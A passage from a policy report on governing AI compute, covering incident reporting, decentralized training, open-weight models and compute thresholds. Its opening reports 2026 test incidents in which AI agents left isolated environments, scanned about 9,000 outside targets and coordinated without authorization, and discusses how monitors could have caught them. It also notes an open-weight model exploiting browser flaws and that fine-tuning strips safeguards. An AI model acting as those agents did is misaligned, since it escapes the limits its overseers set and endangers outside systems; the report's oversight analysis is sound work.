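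In the Hugging Face case, we can only infer what the cloud company could have noticed. OpenAI ran part of its research environment in a public cloud, and the cloud company would have seen which machines were running and how much data they sent. Neither would have looked suspicious. One dataset the agents downloaded was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model, and a research cluster moves far more than that every day. Billing records would have shown only a known customer using its usual machines.

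Records of where the traffic went would have been more useful, because some of the machines were not supposed to reach outside sites. But the agents went through an internal server that was also used to download software from the internet for legitimate purposes. Without OpenAI's help, an outside provider would have had trouble telling the agents' traffic from those downloads.

Anthropic's incidents should have been easier to catch. The company acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. The machines should have had no internet access, so any connection to an outside site was a sign that something was wrong. In one run, the model scanned about 9,000 outside targets, which would have stood out even in a record that listed only addresses and times.

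Again, one can only infer whether a cloud provider could have raised the alarm. The provider would have needed to know that the customer wanted those machines offline. A customer could declare this when renting them, and the provider could then block outside connections or report them automatically without reading any code or data. Checking for outside connections is much easier than judging what an AI agent is trying to do. The public details about timing in the Medicare and Gemini cases are too sparse to support even this kind of inference.

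### Why people report, and why they don't

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for much longer. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but it generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

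People in this system have a personal reason to report quickly, because a report can keep them from losing their license. The state AI laws described earlier give developers much less incentive to do so.

The aviation system also accepts reports of minor events, while most AI laws require reports only after serious harm. A pilot might have reported an event like OpenAI's alert of 27 June as a near miss. No outsider had been hurt, and the staff on call did not think the alert justified stopping a test. A confidential channel would have helped only if someone had recognized that the agents' behavior was worth reporting. OpenAI is now writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, such as unauthorized coordination between agents, which should leave less to the judgment of on-call staff.

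The number of voluntary aviation reports can rise because flying has become more dangerous or because crews trust the reporting system more, so it is a poor measure of how often incidents occur. Measuring under-reporting requires a separate count of the incidents.

The FBI was able to measure how many victims reported attacks when it secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' computers and demanded ransom. In January 2023, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. The figure comes from one group and may not apply to other crimes, but it does not depend on victims choosing to answer a survey.

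Hive's victims at least knew that somebody had attacked them, because the group demanded money. A spy who copies model weights has every reason to stay quiet. The share of incidents that an authority hears about is

share reported = share noticed × share of noticed incidents that someone reports

If victims noticed half of all thefts and reported a fifth of those, the authority would hear about one in ten. These numbers are only an illustration, but neither of the organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, so victims may notice only a small share of AI incidents too. Penalties for failing to report can directly increase only the share of noticed incidents that victims report. To notice more incidents, organizations need better logs and people who read them.

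### Whether reports lead to changes

The clearest effect of reporting in 2026 was that one company's disclosure prompted another to investigate. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement, though it might have found its three incidents eventually anyway.

If OpenAI had told only a regulator, and the regulator had kept the report secret, Anthropic would have had no particular reason to search 141,006 test runs that week. NASA's system avoids this problem by publishing reports without names and sending out safety alerts. An AI regulator could likewise warn other developers about a type of incident within days instead of waiting for an annual summary.

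The companies also changed their procedures. Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, even on a weekend, which is when the agents attacked. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitoring system detecting worrying behavior. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, staff might have paused the test that caused the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach, but only if they had doubted the explanation they settled on.

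Microsoft had stopped charging extra for detailed security logs by the time the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report. But in January 2024, while the board was still working on the report, Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government links to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. The board took this as a sign that the company had not yet fixed its wider security problems.

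It also recommended that CISA check every year which safeguards the major cloud companies had adopted, publish the results and name any company that refused to answer. There is no comparable public check on the promises the AI companies made in July and August 2026. OpenAI let two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its agents' behavior, and Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR. Both arrangements depend on the company's invitation, and examining how a model behaved does not establish whether staff will act on the next alert.

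## AI computing that data-center rules do not reach

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so after their 2026 incidents, investigators could at least have asked a cloud company for its records. Other AI work leaves no records with an outside company, or runs on hardware that is too small or too far away for data-center rules to cover.

### Developers that supervise themselves

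Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX can develop models on their own companies' chips. When they do, no independent provider can compare a declared training run with a bill, check who the customer is or cut off the service. Ansari points out that providers' records do not cover computing on a developer's own premises.

Epoch AI's low estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power is equivalent to one million H100s. One percent of that, or 10,000 H100s, could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month at 40 percent of peak speed. Outside estimates are far too rough to reveal a job of that size, so regulators depend on Google to declare it.

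Cloud providers are not always independent of the AI developers that rent from them, either. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. A provider that suspends a customer it has invested in loses revenue, and its stake may lose value too. Some providers also compete with their customers. Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI while developing its own models (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*). A competitor has less reason to be lenient, but it could misuse what it learns about the customer. For example, a sudden rise in chip use might reveal that a rival has started a large training run. A law that requires providers to monitor their customers would therefore also have to keep the monitoring records away from the providers' own model developers.

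The usual remedy is an outside auditor. At a company's own site, the auditor would need an inventory of the chips, readings from the power meters and network equipment, and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. The auditor could then check these sources against one another. If the logs show a third of the chips idle for a month while the site draws full power, the auditor could ask the company to explain the discrepancy.

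Audits would also have to be frequent, or the logs hard to alter, because a month-long training run can begin and end between annual visits. An auditor can only report a problem, whereas a cloud provider can switch off the machines. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents at the company's invitation. Before a regulator could rely on such work, auditors would need a legal right of entry and some protection against dismissal by a developer that disliked their findings.

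### Training spread over many sites

Most of the tools described so far are designed for large training runs that happen in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends separate terms for two alternatives: "distributed training," in which one organization spreads a run over several of its own clusters, and "decentralized training," in which many participants contribute their own machines.

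The first is mostly a counting problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run over linked sites that would draw 10 gigawatts in total and perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days. Sites that large would be easy to find, so a regulator would only have to add them together, as the US remote-access rule already does for linked data centers.

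Training over the ordinary internet is harder to oversee but also much harder to do, because the participants normally exchange a correction for every parameter after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days. The full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

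Newer methods exchange updates rarely and compress them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used one of these methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters:

1. Each participant receives a copy of the model and a share of the training data.
2. It trains its copy for 30 steps without contacting the others.
3. It calculates how far each parameter has moved, keeps the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, and rounds them to 2 bits each. It saves what it left out and adds it to the next round.
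4. All participants download the selected changes, average them and apply the result, so their copies match again.

Each change also needs 12 bits to record its position in the block. The saving compared with sending all the changes as 32-bit numbers is therefore

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

The participants exchange data only once every 30 steps, so they send about 4,400 times less data than they would by exchanging everything at every step.

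The drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the drift gets worse with more copies. Epoch AI calculates that training eight copies instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power. With 10,000 copies, the run might need six times as many operations for the same result.

About 20 participants with eight B200 chips each took part in the Covenant run, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2 70B. Llama 2, which was trained on nearly twice as much text, still scored higher on several other tests. Import AI calls the new model "a bit old fashioned" for 2026.

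The table compares it with models that companies trained in their own or rented data centers. Most of the figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The figure for Grok 4, the largest known run, comes from Epoch AI. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are outside estimates.

| Model | Training operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
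| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 140 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

Some newer models are probably larger than Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, speculatively estimates the largest model of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Estimates for older models can also be imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4 a figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶, which it calls speculative, and a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

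Lidin and colleagues described their run in March 2026 as the largest of its kind. The company 0G claims its method works for models with 107 billion parameters, but it tested the method in a short trial over a simulated connection and calls this a proof of concept. The network behind Covenant-72B later produced another model, which has only 10 billion parameters, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

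Whether decentralized training will catch up with frontier training depends mainly on how many chips its supporters can gather. Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, which Epoch AI doubts, decentralized runs would match frontier runs around mid-2031. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, had enough power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

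Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more worried about a single wealthy developer that deliberately spreads its hardware across many small sites. His simulation suggests that such a developer could pass every existing legal threshold, at about three times the cost of ordinary training for a run of 10²⁵ operations. The hardware would cost about $31 million for that run and $3.8 billion for a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. These estimates are based on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so the larger ones are long extrapolations.

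He thinks capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic would be largely futile. He prefers a registry of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections, and a registration rule that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Scattered training is inefficient, so it needs more chips than training on a single cluster would, and a registry could record those extra purchases. A registry would also help against customers who split their rentals among several providers, since it would show how many chips each provider has, though not who uses them.

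### Models with published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Securing the weights is then pointless, no provider can cut off a user by closing an account, and the developer does not see users' requests.

The hardware requirement is modest. The memory needed for the weights is

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

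DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 with public weights, takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. It fits on 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, with room left for the working data. At 4 bits, the weights shrink to about 336 gigabytes and fit on a single machine with eight H100s. The strongest open models of 2026 may well be larger, but even one twice the size would fit on 16 H100s at 4 bits.

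Sixteen H100s, including their servers and cooling, draw less than 30 kilowatts, which is below the 500 kilowatts at which the EU's reporting duty for data centers starts. They are also below the US limit on remote access, which is equivalent to 758 H100s.

Such models can already do damage. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, successfully attacked six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and wrote programs to exploit those flaws.

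Open models seem to trail closed ones by less in ability than in training compute. The largest open model by training compute in Rahman's data is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4 took about 13 times as many, a gap equal to a little over a year and a half of growth at the frontier's usual pace. On ability, Ansari cites a study by Cheung which found that Chinese models had reached competitive performance within months of leading US releases, and many Chinese developers publish their weights. Neither comparison measures the lag directly, but GLM 5.3's results make a lag of several years seem unlikely for hacking.

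Training-compute rules would not necessarily cover people who adapt these models. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the operations used in the original training, and adds in his later survey that fine-tuning can remove a developer's built-in safeguards. Filters and account checks on a commercial platform would remain in place, but a user with a private machine does not need the platform.

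Data-center rules still matter for open models run at large scale. A criminal who wants to run thousands of copies at once needs far more than 16 chips. Unless he can buy them, he has to rent them, which subjects him to identity checks and lets the provider close his account.

### Fixed thresholds and better methods

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Rahman uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improves about threefold a year. A legal threshold that stays the same therefore permits more each year:

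ability-equivalent compute = threshold × gᵗ

where g is the yearly improvement and t the number of years. With g = 3, a developer that stays just under 10²⁵ operations can after two years build what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ at the start. At a rate of five, the result would be 25 × 10²⁵, and at a rate of two only 4 × 10²⁵. These two rates are illustrations, but they show how much depends on a number that nobody can measure precisely. The estimate of three covers pretraining only, and improvements in reinforcement learning or in the way a model reasons before it answers could add to it.

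Each dollar also buys more computing operations every year, 1.37 times as many by Rahman's estimate. Together with better methods, this makes a given ability about four times cheaper to train after one year and 17 times cheaper after two. Finished models are also getting cheaper to use. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

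Large training runs do not guarantee better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers blame weaker algorithms.

A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It projects about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A government that wants to supervise only the leading developers has to raise the threshold about fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs, while one worried about a particular dangerous ability has to lower it threefold a year. Starting from 10²⁵, the first threshold would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years and the second 1.1 × 10²⁴, more than 200 times lower.

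The lower number would be very hard to enforce. The 760 H100s in the earlier example, which need 385 days for 10²⁵ operations, would reach 1.1 × 10²⁴ in about six weeks.

### Chips made and hosted outside US reach

The US applies its export rules to some chips made abroad with US technology, but US officials cannot inspect a data center in China. The number of AI chips in China is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (5.5 percent) to Chinese owners. Bogaart and colleagues put China's share of the computing power installed since 2022 at about 10 percent. Chinese companies may own some of the chips whose owners Epoch AI could not trace, which would explain part of the difference.

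Both figures include imported chips, so China's own output must be smaller. If smuggled chips supply at least a third of China's computing power, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, and the 10 percent includes them, then chips made in China and legal imports together make up at most about 7 percent of the world total. This is an upper limit on what Chinese factories have contributed so far, but it does not measure how many chips they can make in a year, which matters more for the future.

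Huawei's Ascend 910C chips are usable. By the specifications Rahman lists, each is about 60 percent as fast as Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. To compensate, Huawei joins 384 of them in its CloudMatrix system, which is about 1.4 times as fast as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. A country with enough electricity and factories could build frontier clusters this way.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms supply the fast memory AI chips need. Stewart cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in this supply chain. Experts disagree about how long China will stay more exposed. Ansari cites Shrivastava, who calls Chinese chipmaking "generations behind" in key areas, and Cheung, who sees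 some Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs.

Export controls may speed up a rival's development of its own technology. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls have this effect, while lenient ones encourage evasion. China's government could apply most of the tools in the preceding sections to its own data centers, but it would do so for its own purposes, and the United States would learn the results only under an agreement that both sides could verify.

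### Governing AI by governing all computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this approach starts from a mistake. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that "AI governance" is "just digital governance", because "AI" is a loose label for many applications of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. He says these applications are too varied, and too hard to separate from ordinary computing, to regulate as a distinct thing. Anyone who tried would end up regulating data, chips, the internet, cloud companies and software all at once.

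Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* uses three short case studies to show that large-scale machine learning has been part of the internet since its rise, and that it raised the same policy concerns then as now. He argues that governments should address those concerns through existing law on privacy, competition or speech, and that new controls on computing would restrict free expression and innovation for little gain. He also doubts that such controls could work, since states compete with one another and none has authority over the whole system.

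Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature, and the preceding pages give some evidence for it. A rule meant to reach every copy of GLM 5.3 would have to cover any office with one or two servers, and a rule against training over the internet would have to cover private connections.

Mueller's argument is weaker against rules for the largest clusters. Almost nobody needs 100,000 AI chips for ordinary computing, and a license for such a cluster does not affect a person with a laptop. His historical point is also less convincing for AI's newest abilities. Early internet recommendation systems raised questions about privacy and bias, but they could not break into a browser on their own. The dispute is therefore largely about where to set the threshold. The lower a government sets it, the more its AI policy becomes the general control of computing that Mueller describes.

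### Who gains power from the rules

Mueller also warns that proposals of this kind can require "extraordinary centralizations of power". If the law requires the few companies that own most of the world's AI compute to keep records on their customers, verify them and cut them off, those companies gain information about smaller rivals and a legal duty they could use as a pretext for refusing service. They can also spread the cost of compliance over far more chips than a small provider can.

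Governments could abuse the same tools. Ansari warns that dominant AI companies could capture the regulator, that rules could suppress academic and open-source research, and that authoritarian states could use chip registries against their opponents. Remote controls built into chips would also give the few countries that produce chips power over everyone who imports them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that certain training runs should require approval from all or a majority of a defined group of governments, so that no government could permit them alone, but nobody has worked out this proposal in detail.

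Covenant-72B presents its work partly as an answer to the concentration of AI development in the largest companies. The project aims to let people without their own data centers help build large models. A government that suppressed decentralized training to protect its thresholds would also suppress one of the few ways to build such models without relying on those companies. The case for suppressing it is weak at its present scale, a thousandth of Grok 4's.

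The safeguards described earlier include high thresholds, a right to go to court and records that normally stay with the provider. They limit abuse by providers better than abuse by governments, because a government that controls the courts can obtain the records.

### What still needs a large cluster

The most capable models still come from very large clusters, which is the best reply to all these objections. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. With cooling, they would draw roughly 250 megawatts, and satellite images have reliably identified data centers above about 10 megawatts. The roughly 160 chips used in the Covenant run would need about 110 years to do the same work.

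Controlling such clusters delays wider access to new AI abilities. If the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it will take about three and a half years for an ability that first appears in a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to require fewer than 10²⁵. At a factor of five, it will take less than two and a half years. This delay can disappear entirely if the leading developers publish their weights or fail to keep them secure, because anyone with a copy can skip the training.

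Even a short delay is useful if somebody acts on it. The Firefox test succeeded because users had not yet installed patches that already existed. If software makers learn early that the newest closed models can exploit flaws before users install the patches, they can speed up their updates before an open model with the same skill appears. To warn them, a government needs to know which developers are at the frontier and what their models can do, but it does not need to control every chip.

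As violations require less compute, the clusters involved will shrink and become harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first task to become impossible. Tracking new chips from the factory will remain possible for longer because so few companies can make them. In an emergency, governments could halt production at a handful of plants, but this would not affect the roughly 20 million AI chips already in use.
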